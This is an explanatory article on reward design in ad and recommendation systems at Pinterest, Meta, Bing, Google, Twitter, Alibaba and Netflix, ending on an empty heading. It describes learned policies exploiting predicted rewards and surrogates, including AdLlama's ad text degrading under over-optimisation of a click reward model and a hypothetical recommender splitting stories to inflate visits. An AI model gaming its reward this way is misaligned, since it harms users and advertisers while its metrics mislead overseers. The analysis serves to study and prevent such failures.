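The main version, R0, uses different weights for ads that pay for different events.

| Advertiser pays for | Estimated revenue | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | p(click) × bid | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conversions | p(conversion) × bid | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
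| Impressions | bid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward uses known bids for ads that were shown, but every user response in it is a prediction, even though clicks can be checked in the log. The revenue is also an estimate, because it is based on the bid rather than the price the advertiser paid. Only the reward for ads billed per impression contains no prediction about the user.

DRL-PUT relies much less on simulation than GPR, which trains on ads that nobody may ever see. It learns from the real serving system, with its current budgets and business rules, and scores an ad that someone saw. However, the utility score and the reward use the same kinds of prediction. Suppose the ranker predicts a 6% chance of a click for an ad with a misleading headline, when the true chance is 3%. A high click weight helps the ad win, and the reward then includes the same overestimate.

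Using the recorded click would remove that error but make the rewards sparse, and RecoMind's team, also at Pinterest, saw no improvement with yes-or-no rewards. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Pinterest policy for the home feed that does learn from recorded saves and impressions. The policy has only 49 settings and explores on up to 1.25% of requests, so each setting can get about 50 times the share of traffic that a setting would get in DRL-PUT.

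### Revenue alone, or revenue with clicks

The revenue-only reward, R1, drops the last three terms. R2 keeps revenue, clicks and long clicks, with the same α and β for all ads:

R1: r = estimated revenue

R2: r = estimated revenue + α × p(click) + β × p(long click)

The table shows the live changes relative to manual tuning in the segment where DRL-PUT was applied. Revenue per impression is calculated from the first two columns.

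| Reward | Revenue | Impressions | Click rate | Long-click rate | Conversion rate | Revenue per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0: combined | −0.16% | −0.08% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% | −0.1% |
| R1: revenue only | +0.23% | −0.64% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% | +0.9% |
| R2: revenue and clicks | −1.29% | −1.04% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% | −0.3% |

Yang and colleagues describe the traffic in the main test as high-volume, but they don't give its share of the total or the length of any test. They report significance only for R0, whose changes in revenue and impressions were not significant. They call R1's effect on revenue clearly positive, but a gain of 0.23% could be noise.

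R1 brought in about 0.4 percentage points more revenue than R0, but its click rate was 10.5 points lower, its long-click rate 11.5 points lower and its conversion rate 7.6 points lower. Long clicks fell by more than clicks did, so the remaining clicks were shorter on average.

The direction of this result follows largely from the formula. If a request has room for one ad, ranking by estimated revenue alone, with every engagement weight at zero, gives the highest estimated revenue. A policy trained on R1 should therefore learn to push those weights as low as their permitted ranges allow, which removes the value managers had placed on engagement. R1 is close to GPR's revenue-based reward.

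The fall in conversions is more surprising, because Pinterest earns nothing from advertisers who pay per conversion unless a conversion happens. One possible reason is that a high bid can make up for a low probability of conversion. An ad with a 1% chance of a conversion and a $100 bid has an estimated revenue of $1.00, while one with a 2% chance and a $40 bid has $0.80. R1 favours the first ad, although it is half as likely to lead to a conversion. R1 may also have moved impressions towards advertisers who pay for something other than conversions.

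R2 improved what its extra terms rewarded, but revenue fell by 1.29%. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to engaging ads with lower immediate revenue winning more often. That can't be the whole explanation, because revenue per impression fell by only 0.3%. Most of the loss came from a drop in the number of ads shown, which they don't explain.

Whether R2 helped advertisers depends on what "conversion rate" means, which Yang and colleagues don't define precisely. If it means conversions per click, total conversions rose by about 8.7% because the extra clicks outweighed the lower rate. If it means conversions per impression, total conversions fell by about 2.1%. R1 reduced total conversions on either definition, by 7.6% or 6.9%.

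The team then adjusted the reward separately for different kinds of ad. For ads billed per impression, R3 rewarded scaled-up revenue instead of clicks. Revenue from these ads rose by 0.21%, compared with a fall of 1.43% under R2, but the gain in click rate shrank from 15.87% to 0.97%. For ads billed per conversion, R4 kept predicted conversions as the only measure of user value. The conversion rate rose by 0.28%, compared with a fall of 1.09% under R3, but the revenue gain shrank from 1.20% to 0.17%.

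### The price of a long click

In an invented example, two advertisers pay per click, and each ad has a 2% chance of a click. A loan-comparison site bids $2, but only a quarter of its clicks are long clicks, where the visitor stays for more than 30 seconds. A bootmaker bids $1, and three-quarters of its clicks are long. The only engagement term adds w dollars for each long click.

| Per 1,000 impressions | Loan site | Bootmaker |
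|---|---|---|
| Estimated revenue | $40 | $20 |
| Long clicks | 5 | 15 |
| Total value at w = $1 | $45 | $35 |
| Total value at w = $2 | $50 | $50 |
| Total value at w = $3 | $55 | $65 |

The preferred ad changes at w = $2, where 40 + 5w = 20 + 15w. Choosing the bootmaker's ad means giving up $20 for ten more long clicks, so it is the right choice only if each one is worth more than $2. No one can work out from the log what a long click is worth to Pinterest. If the reserve price b is $30 per thousand impressions, the bootmaker's ad can't win at any weight.

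A prediction error moves the switching point. If the bootmaker's ad gets only nine long clicks, the choice should change at $5 instead of $2. With long clicks valued at $3 each, the policy would then show the bootmaker's ad, worth $47 per thousand impressions, instead of the loan site's ad, worth $55.

R0's weights are harder to interpret than w because they aren't prices. Yang and colleagues found that training was faster and more stable when they rescaled each predicted probability so that the lowest in a batch became 0 and the highest became 1. The implied price of a long click therefore depends on the batch, and someone who sets β may not know what price they have chosen. The bootmaker's ad has a 1.5% chance of a long click, one percentage point more than the loan site's. If predictions in the batch run from 0% to 5%, rescaling turns that one-point difference into 0.2. With β at 0.5 and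 revenue in dollars, this adds $0.10 to the reward for one impression, or $10 for each extra long click. If the predictions run from 0% to 10%, the price is $5.

### Who chooses the weights

R0 raised clicks, long clicks and conversions with no significant loss of revenue in its segment, which supports the reply that a well-chosen weighted reward solves the problem. Revenue across the platform rose significantly, by 0.27%. That gain must have come from ads outside the segment, although Yang and colleagues don't explain how. The old settings evidently left room to improve engagement with little or no loss of revenue. Once a policy has used up that room, however, improving one metric means worsening another, and the training method can't determine how much of one to give up for the other.

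Zhou and colleagues' home-feed policy makes this choice explicit. One part of the model predicts the probability that a request leads to at least one save, and another predicts the probability of at least one impression of a related pin. For each request, the policy then chooses the setting with the highest value of

α × p(related-pin impression) + (1 − α) × p(save)

This α differs from the one in DRL-PUT's reward, and staff can change it without retraining the model. The team estimated the results for 25 values offline, using logged requests where the random setting matched the policy's choice. It then tested three values live for two weeks, each on 1% of home-feed traffic. A successful session is one with at least one key positive action.

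| α | Saves, offline estimate | Saves, live | Related-pin impressions, offline estimate | Related-pin impressions, live | Successful sessions, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

The offline estimates ranked the three values correctly on both measures, though they got the direction wrong once. They can't identify the best value, because each is worse than another in some respect. The value that produced the most saves also had the worst result for successful sessions.

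*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that platform employees usually choose such weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. The choice can have large consequences. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Internal evidence later linked the weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxic content.

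The added terms are also proxies. A user may stay on a page for 30 seconds because she likes the boots or because she can't find the price. Advertisers can also exploit this, for instance by putting the price at the end of a video. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* reports that Pinterest worked with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute on a guide to signals other than engagement.

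Even a signal that reflects value well may deserve a low weight. In Milli and colleagues' simplest model, where nobody manipulates the signals, the best weight for a behaviour is proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction

Value-faithfulness is how much more often users show the behaviour with the better of two items. If it is twice as high for long clicks as for clicks, but long clicks are rarer and their predictions have four times the variance, long clicks should get half the weight of clicks. R0 uses the same ratio for ads that pay per click, but Yang and colleagues don't say how they chose it, and because of the rescaling, it isn't really a ratio between clicks and long clicks. Applying the formula would also require a measure of what users value, which click logs don't contain.

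### AdLlama and the missing conversions

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained with clicks as the main reward. AdLlama suggests new versions of an advertiser's ad text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore.

The reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of ads written by people. The two ads in a pair differed only in their main text, and each had at least 2,000 impressions. The model gives each text a score, and the predicted probability that the first text has the higher click rate is

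1 / (1 + e^(−(score₁ − score₂)))

It picked the text with the higher click rate in about 57% of new pairs, against 50% for guessing. Part of the difficulty is noise in the recorded click rates. If two texts have true click rates of about 3% and one rate is a tenth higher than the other, the better text will have the higher recorded rate only about 71% of the time after 2,000 impressions each, so even a perfect judge would score only about 71% on such pairs.

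Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama to maximise these scores using PPO, with a KL penalty and a penalty for long texts. The scores rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the texts became irrelevant or repetitive, which they attribute to over-optimisation. They chose the final version using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgements.

The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half used AdLlama and the rest used a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is statistically significant but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so some of the gain may have come from giving Meta's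 delivery system more versions to choose from rather than from better writing.

The published results cover clicks, impressions, and the number of ads and ad versions that advertisers created, but not conversions. Jiang and colleagues say that conversion rate is the true goal and that they used click rate because conversions are too sparse and noisy. Yet they describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which clicks alone can't establish. With 6.7% more clicks per impression, sales per impression fall if the share of clicks that lead to a sale drops by more than 6.3%. An advertiser who pays per click would also pay for the extra clicks.

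A single version of an ad may produce only a few conversions, which is a good reason not to train on them. Sparsity is a weaker reason to leave conversions out of the evaluation, which could have pooled ten weeks of sales from about 17,000 advertisers in each group.

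## Google, Bing and Twitter: when revenue and clicks misstate long-term value

AdLlama's test ran for ten weeks, but some effects of ads and recommendations take longer to appear. For example, users may gradually click less or stop coming back. Even a perfect prediction of this week's clicks and revenue would not account for these effects.

### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a Bing experiment that gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives judged progress mainly by its share of all searches and by revenue, so the bug looked like a large improvement by those measures.

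Users who didn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads looked better next to bad results. If queries rose by exactly 10% and revenue by exactly 30%, revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30 / 1.10). Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three factors:

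queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters fix the number of users in each group, so a change can affect only sessions per user and queries per session. More sessions per user is a good sign, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session is ambiguous, because it rises when people need several attempts to find an answer and falls when they either find it quickly or give up.

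Suppose someone normally has ten Bing sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries in total. When the results get worse, she has nine sessions with 2.5 queries in each, or 22.5 in total. Her queries have risen by 12.5%, although she uses Bing less often. Kohavi and colleagues don't say how the bug affected sessions.

An accurate simulator would have predicted the gains in queries and revenue. A policy trained in it to control the search results, with a revenue-only reward like the one Pinterest tested for ads, would have learned to make the results worse. Comparing the simulator with past A/B tests wouldn't have revealed a problem, because its predictions would have matched their results.

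Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments, and looked for revenue gains that didn't reduce it. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes another Bing experiment in which revenue rose dramatically without a significant decline in measures of user experience. But a small decline can be hard to detect. For several of Bing's key metrics, Kohavi and colleagues found that running an experiment for longer didn't narrow the confidence interval.

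### How Google measured ad blindness

The bug affected behaviour immediately. Google's search-ads team studied a slower effect, in which users learn from the ads they see and become less willing (ad blindness) or more willing (ad sightedness) to click on later ones.

A long A/B test can't isolate this learning effect, because the difference between the groups also includes the immediate effect of the change. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that seasonal variation and system updates can alter the immediate effect by more than the size of the learning effect. They found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

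Their first design gives both groups the same system for a period after the test. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they experienced during the test. This works, but the result is available only after the test ends, which can take months.

The second design measures users' learning while it happens. One group gets the new system every day. Each day, Google also gives the new system for one day to a fresh random sample of users who nearly always have the old one. Suppose the new system shows more ads, and on day 60 the long-exposed group clicks on 2.8% of them while the one-day group clicks on 3.0%. Both groups have the same system that day, so the longer exposure has reduced users' willingness to click by about 7%.

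Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the ads' average quality. *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien's 2015 conference paper, concludes that users learn from both the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages the ads link to.

Google identified users by cookies, which are small files stored in a browser. People who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, so the measured learning could partly reflect who stayed in the study. Hohnhold and colleagues consider this unlikely, because ad quality predicted the changes and there is no obvious reason why it would predict a bias in cookies. The design can't measure how advertisers respond, because it assigns users rather than advertisers to groups.

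### What learning does to revenue

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, use a revenue formula that they describe as analogous to Google's:

revenue = sessions × (ads shown / session) × (clicks / ad shown) × (cost / click)

Showing more ads immediately raises the second factor. The first may then fall as users visit less, the third as they learn to ignore ads, and the fourth if advertisers leave because their ads have become less effective.

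In a hypothetical example, a policy shows 10% more ads per session. The extra ads are a little less relevant, so clicks per ad immediately fall by 3%. As users learn, their willingness to click eventually falls by a further 8%. Hohnhold and colleagues found that exponential curves describe learning reasonably well, so this example uses 8% × (1 − e^(−t/60)) for this further fall after t days. The number of sessions and the cost of a click stay the same.

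| Time since the change | Fall in clicks per ad due to learning | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0% | +6.7% |
| 14 days | 1.7% | +4.9% |
| 90 days | 6.2% | +0.1% |
| Eventually | 8.0% | −1.8% |

A two-week A/B test would accurately measure an average gain of about 5.8% over that period, so the company would launch a change that eventually loses money.

Retraining the simulator wouldn't correct the policy either. Once users click 8% less on all ads, a retrained ranker predicts 8% fewer clicks for every candidate. GRPO removes any factor shared by all candidates in a group, so the policy would keep selecting the same ads. The reward for one request doesn't record how earlier ads changed the user.

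Google acted on its long-term measurements. In 2011, it changed the ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

LinkedIn's results are less dramatic. Yan and colleagues varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile feed, normally six posts, from three to nine. Each spacing was shown all the time to about a million members, and about 50 million others saw a test spacing 0.42% of the time. After three months, members who always saw more ads clicked on a smaller share of them than members who saw the same spacing only occasionally. But this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate effect, and more ads still generally meant more revenue.

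The experiment may have missed part of the harm because most of the long-term effects were still growing when Yan and colleagues reported them. Total activity in the feed showed no measurable long-term effect, but the number of people taking part did change over time. The most active members account for most of the activity, so the total can stay steady while occasional visitors stop taking part. A reward based on total clicks could also miss this loss.

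### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Clicks can also be a poor guide to what people want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

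The researchers recruited 806 people in the United States through a paid crowd-working site in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid the page while it did so. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets in random order. The study was an audit with a survey rather than a live A/B test, so it didn't change anyone's feed.

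The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations of the chronological ratings. The last four rows cover only tweets that participants considered political or social.

| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
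| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

If the ratings were normally distributed, an average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. All these differences are statistically significant. The language model GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' content showed the same general pattern, so the results don't depend only on participants' political reading of the tweets.

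Readers reported that the ranked tweets made them feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings keep users. Readers also didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. Earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking increased time on the platform, so a reward based on time spent would not have steered a policy away from it.

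The team then built a third timeline from the tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one. This part of the study was exploratory and drew only on tweets the team had already collected. Nobody used the timeline over a period of weeks, so it's unknown whether people would have been happier with it or would have left Twitter.

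Stated preferences have other weaknesses as a goal. People may say in a survey that they want thoughtful posts because they'd like to be the sort of person who does. They may also sincerely want less of something that would be good for them or for public debate. Milli and colleagues warn that their third timeline could reinforce users' existing political views. Since a platform can't ask about every post, it would also need a model to predict the answers, and a policy could exploit that model's errors just as it exploits errors in predicted clicks.

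But these objections don't make engagement a better standard, because the log records how long someone spends on a tweet but not why. Someone who spends two minutes on an insulting tweet may be enjoying it, checking whether it's true or writing an angry reply.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a later and longer experiment, which compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts over two months. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content while people continued to enjoy the platform. Enjoyment was still self-reported, but participants reported it after using the feed rather than after rating twenty tweets.

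### Choosing a surrogate

A company can't wait months for the outcome of every training update, so it usually substitutes a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts the long-term outcome. ByteDance's 14-day repurchase score is one example. Google also built a model that uses short-term measures of ad quality to predict how willing users will eventually be to click.

Let S be the surrogate and Y the long-term outcome. The surrogate condition is that, for every value s,

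average of Y given S = s under the new policy = average of Y given S = s under the old policy

In other words, once you know someone's value of S, knowing which policy they had doesn't help you predict Y. If this holds, and the relation between S and Y in past data still applies, the company can calculate the long-term effect from the short-term data:

effect on Y = sum over s of (average Y given S = s) × (share with S = s under the new policy − share under the old policy)

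A surrogate can correlate strongly with the long-term outcome and still mispredict the effect of a change. Suppose a news app wants people to keep subscribing, and uses visits in the first two weeks as its surrogate. Of users who visit five times, 50% still subscribe after six months, and of those who visit six times, 55% do. The app then sends reminder emails that bring every five-visit user back once more, but change nobody's decision about subscribing. The surrogate predicts a gain of five percentage points for these users, but the actual gain is zero, because the emails added a visit without making them resemble the users who already visited six times.

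Bing's query count could fail for the same reason. People who search often may well be the most loyal users, but making someone search twice for the same answer raises the count without making them more loyal.

### Validating a surrogate

The reminder example shows why a company should validate a surrogate across experiments and not just across users. To do this, the company compares the change in S with the later change in Y for each past experiment. If the two move together across many kinds of experiment, the surrogate is probably useful for similar experiments in future.

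Google had very few data points for validation because each one required a study that usually lasted about three months. Several studies also tested similar changes, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. If three studies all removed low-quality ads, a model fitted to two of them will easily predict the third. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore advise keeping related studies together when testing a model, and using simple, interpretable models.

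Their model predicted users' reactions to a fairly wide range of changes to Google's ads, and the team used it to set long-term objectives for the ad system. It didn't cover interface changes, which they found much harder to model. A policy that learned to redesign ads could therefore make changes whose effects the model hasn't been shown to predict.

Validation also gets harder as the outcome gets closer to what the company cares about. Wilm and Normann's test at OTTO estimated the link between recall and live clicks precisely, but not the link between their offline order metric and live conversions, because conversions are much rarer than clicks. A 1% improvement in the order metric was associated with a rise in the conversion rate of between 0.33% and 2.19% (95% interval). Validating against subscriptions six months later would need even more data.

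### How a policy can break the surrogate

A surrogate can predict the long-term outcome in every past experiment and still fail once a policy trains on it. Suppose the news app has run 20 experiments, all of which changed only which articles it recommended. Each extra 0.1 visits per user came with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the share of users subscribed after six months, so visits predicted subscriptions perfectly in all 20.

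The company now rewards a policy for predicted visits and lets it choose both the articles and how to present them. Better articles can add 0.2 visits per user. The policy also learns to split a story into daily instalments, which adds one visit per user but annoys people.

| Change | Extra visits per user | Predicted change in subscribers | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better articles | +0.2 | +1 point | +1 point |
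| Stories in instalments | +1.0 | +5 points | −2 points |
| Both | +1.2 | +6 points | −1 point |

The simulator can predict every visit correctly, and an A/B test would confirm the 1.2 extra visits. The 20 past experiments couldn't have revealed the problem, because none of them tested splitting a story. Visits predicted subscriptions as long as the only way to get more visits was to recommend better articles. Training led the recommender to split stories instead, because that produced more reward.

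Surrogates can still be useful. If the policy had controlled only the choice of articles, as in the earlier experiments, the prediction would have been correct. A surrogate is therefore safest when the policy can change only what past experiments changed, and by similar amounts.

Another approach is to model how users change instead of summarising the change in one measure. PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift* describes a proposed auction in which a user's click rate depends on the ads shown in the previous round. An ad's score combines the advertiser's bid with a prediction of how showing the ad will affect later engagement and revenue. For the policy that shows 10% more ads, this could lower each extra ad's score to account for the later clicks it will prevent. But it requires predicting how much one ad changes a user's future behaviour, which is harder to learn from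 a log than whether the user clicked.

Google's cohort design could check either approach. The company would keep a random group of users on the old policy for several months while others got the new one, then give both groups the same policy and compare their behaviour. If the system updated its policy every day, the test would measure the combined effect of all the versions users had seen, so it could show that training was driving people away but not which update had started it.

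## Alibaba, Netflix and Kuaishou: constraining the simulated reward or doing without it

Google's cohort design can show that a policy is harming a service, but only after the policy has been in use for months. Other methods try, during training, to stop the policy from exploiting its reward. ByteDance averaged several reward models, AdaGRPO ignored a ranker's scores where they looked unreliable, and Virtual Taobao penalised unusual actions. Alibaba's advertising team still uses a learned reward but keeps the policy close to logged behaviour. Researchers at Netflix propose training only on recorded rewards, and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has moved from a reward model to feedback from live users.

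### Ten bidding policies, simulated and live

Auto-bidding software bids on an advertiser's behalf to get the most value from a fixed budget. It sets each bid by multiplying the impression's estimated value by a factor that it adjusts during the day. Developers usually trained bidding policies in a simulator built from past auctions. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) compared ten policies' scores in Alibaba's simulator with their results in live A/B tests.

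| Rank in simulator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live change | −2.5% | +3.1% | −3.2% | +1.2% | +4.3% | +4.3% | +4.4% | −1.5% | +3.6% | +3.8% |

The policy that the simulator ranked first lost 2.5% in live testing, while the one it ranked last gained 3.8%. The top five policies in the simulator's ranking gained 0.6% on average, and the bottom five gained 2.9%. The rank correlation between simulated and live results is about −0.5, but ten policies are too few to rule out chance, so the simulator's ranking may have been uninformative rather than systematically reversed.

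Mou, Huo and colleagues identify two main causes. The first is that the simulator contains only the second stage of the real two-stage auction. The first stage uses a rough valuation to cut about a million advertisers to about a hundred, and the second uses a more accurate one to pick the winner. Suppose an impression has a rough value of 6 and an accurate value of 10, and the policy multiplies the value by 1.25 to set the bid. The first-stage bid is 7.5, below the cut-off of 9, so the real advertiser is eliminated. The simulator skips that stage and records a win, because the second-stage bid of 12.5 exceeds the price of 12.

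The second cause is that market prices in the simulator stay fixed. In the real system they depend on every advertiser's bids, which can change while the policy is training.

Their remedy is to stop using the simulator and explore in the live system, but only within a narrow range around the bids of a policy already known to be safe. If changing a bid by one unit can reduce the day's total value by at most L, and the policy explores for n time steps, the range (ignoring discounting) is

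largest permitted change = acceptable loss / (L × n)

With an acceptable loss of 100, L = 20 and n = 10, the policy may raise or lower each bid by 0.5. The proof assumes, among other things, that the number of impressions won at each stage never exceeds a fixed multiple of the bid. The method gives the policy true rewards, but real advertisers bear any losses from the experiments. A bid far outside the range also remains untested, even if it would be much better.

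### AIGB-Pearl's two constraints

A later Alibaba method, AIGB-Pearl, returns to offline training. In *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe a planner that generates a trajectory, in effect a spending plan for the whole bidding period, and a separate controller that turns the plan into bids. Earlier planners of this kind learned to imitate logged trajectories of a given quality, measured as value won per unit of budget. In use, engineers asked for slightly better quality than any in the log and hoped the planner would extrapolate sensibly.

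AIGB-Pearl adds an evaluator, a reward model trained on the log to predict a trajectory's quality. The planner trains to maximise the evaluator's score. Without limits, the planner could find a plan that the evaluator scores too highly, such as one that spends the whole budget in the morning. The method therefore adds two kinds of constraint.

The KL constraint keeps the planner reproducing logged trajectories when engineers request quality levels found in the logs. It penalises the planner for giving logged behaviour too little probability, whereas GRPO's KL term penalises a policy for favouring choices that are unlikely under the reference policy. On its own, the KL constraint doesn't cover the higher quality levels that engineers request when they use the planner.

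A Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as its input changes, covers that case. When the requested quality rises slightly, the planner may change the trajectory only slightly. Suppose a trajectory lists the share of the budget spent in each hour, the best logged quality is 5.0 and engineers ask for 5.5. With a limit of 0.5, the hourly shares may change by at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in total, on average. Moving 12.5% of the budget from evening to morning would reach that maximum. The evaluator also has a Lipschitz condition, so a small change in a trajectory can't cause a large jump in its score.

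Together, these conditions limit the fidelity gap:

|true quality − score| ≤ δ + (1 + k) × C × [(1 + ε) × y × L + √κ]

Here δ is the evaluator's average error on the log, C is the fastest rate at which true quality can change with the trajectory, and kC is the same rate for the evaluator. y is the best logged quality, (1 + ε) × y is the quality engineers request, L is the planner's Lipschitz limit, and κ is the KL limit.

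The guarantee assumes that true quality changes smoothly, at a rate no higher than C, and that the trained models satisfy their conditions. Training penalises violations but does not rule them out. Mou, Lv and colleagues estimate C at 1.62 and report 2.2 for the evaluator. For the planner, they measured 0.56 against a limit of 0.50. They consider these values close enough to count as satisfying the constraints, but the values come from 8,000 sampled pairs of trajectories, and an unsampled pair could be worse.

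Even with these values, the bound is too loose to certify a policy. Here (1 + k) × C is 1.62 + 2.2 = 3.82, and multiplying by 0.56 gives 2.14. The bound therefore permits an error of more than twice the best quality in the log, before adding δ or κ. It is useful for identifying which quantities to control, but experiments are needed to show that controlling them helps.

### Simulated and live gains at Taobao

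The team compared AIGB-Pearl with other methods in an open-source simulator with 30 advertisers, then in 19-day live tests on Taobao with 6,000 advertisers. The second column gives the range over three of the four simulated budgets, calculated from the published scores. The last column is calculated from the live totals.

| Compared with | GMV in simulation | GMV live | Spending live | GMV per unit of spending live |
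|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffBid, an imitation method | +2.1% to +4.6% | +3.00% | +1.10% | +1.9% |
| Decision Transformer, an imitation method | +2.9% to +5.4% | +3.30% | +0.66% | +2.6% |
| MOPO, an offline reinforcement learning method | +4.6% to +6.9% | +3.13% | −1.77% | +5.0% |
| USCB, trained in a hand-built simulator | +8.1% to +14.7% | +3.43% | −0.78% | +4.2% |

AIGB-Pearl won every comparison, but its lead over USCB was much larger in simulation than live. Some of the older methods also did much better than others in simulation, whereas AIGB-Pearl's live lead was close to 3% over all four. The simulated and live policies learned from different data, so this isn't a clean test of the simulator. The team gives no confidence intervals for the live gains. The GMV gain over the two imitation methods was again about 3% on 4,000 advertisers whose trajectories weren't in the training data.

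Eight-day live tests measured each constraint separately. Adding the KL constraint raised GMV by 1.09% and spending by 1.01%, so advertisers got almost the same return. Adding the Lipschitz constraint raised GMV by 1.81% and spending by only 0.78%, so their return improved, unless the difference is noise. The team removed both constraints only in offline tests, where some of the resulting plans spent too much and others left budget unused.

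On the Taobao data, the evaluator ranked pairs of held-out trajectories correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 77% on its training data. But like the reward-model tests at MARS and ByteDance, this test covers only logged examples, not the plans the planner generates during training.

The constraints limit gains as well as errors. Mou, Lv and colleagues also bound how far the trained planner can fall short of the best possible one, and the bound gets worse as the best plan gets further from the log. If every advertiser in the log spread its spending over the day, but the best plan was to spend nothing before 8 p.m., the planner couldn't learn that plan in one round of training. Like the 2022 simulator, the constraints also don't account for competitors' reactions.

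### Why Netflix's researchers reject reward models

*Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) argues for removing the learned reward from training altogether, because each user tries only a small part of a catalogue. A reward model has to guess almost everything else, and a policy can exploit its many overestimates. DPO needs preference pairs, which users rarely supply, so a reward model usually has to provide them and the problem remains. Inverse propensity scoring isn't an option either because, as at Meta, the probabilities it needs are unavailable.

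Their method trains only on items that users tried, and gives more weight to those with higher recorded rewards. For a batch of n examples, the loss is

loss = −(1/n) × sum over i of e^(rᵢ/λ) × log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the user's history, aᵢ is the logged item, rᵢ is its recorded reward, such as a star rating, and λ is the temperature. The formula comes from maximising the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the logged behaviour π₀. The policy that does this best is

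π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × e^(r/λ)

The log already contains each item in proportion to π₀, so weighting the examples by e^(r/λ) leads to this policy even if π₀ is unknown.

In an invented example, viewers with the same history each chose one of three films. Of these viewers, 10% chose a documentary with a recorded rating of 5, 30% chose a drama with a recorded rating of 4, and 60% chose a blockbuster with a recorded rating of 2. The last two columns give the true average rating of the policy's recommendations, first if all the recorded ratings are right, then if the documentary's true rating is only 1.

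| Training | Weights (documentary : drama : blockbuster) | Resulting policy | Average if ratings are right | Average if the documentary deserves a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 : 1 : 1 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 2.90 | 2.50 |
| Weight = rating | 2.5 : 2 : 1 | 17%, 41%, 41% | 3.34 | 2.66 |
| λ = 4 | 2.1 : 1.6 : 1 | 16%, 38%, 46% | 3.24 | 2.60 |
| λ = 1 | 20 : 7.4 : 1 | 42%, 46%, 12% | 4.17 | 2.50 |
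| λ = 0.5 | 403 : 55 : 1 | 70%, 29%, 1% | 4.68 | 1.87 |

A low temperature makes better use of accurate ratings but magnifies the effect of a wrong one. At λ = 0.5, the mistaken rating makes the policy worse than plain imitation. A fourth film that nobody has tried gets no weight at any temperature. The weights for films that have been tried are always positive, so even a very bad rating never counts directly against a film and only gives it less support than the others.

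### What the theory and experiments support

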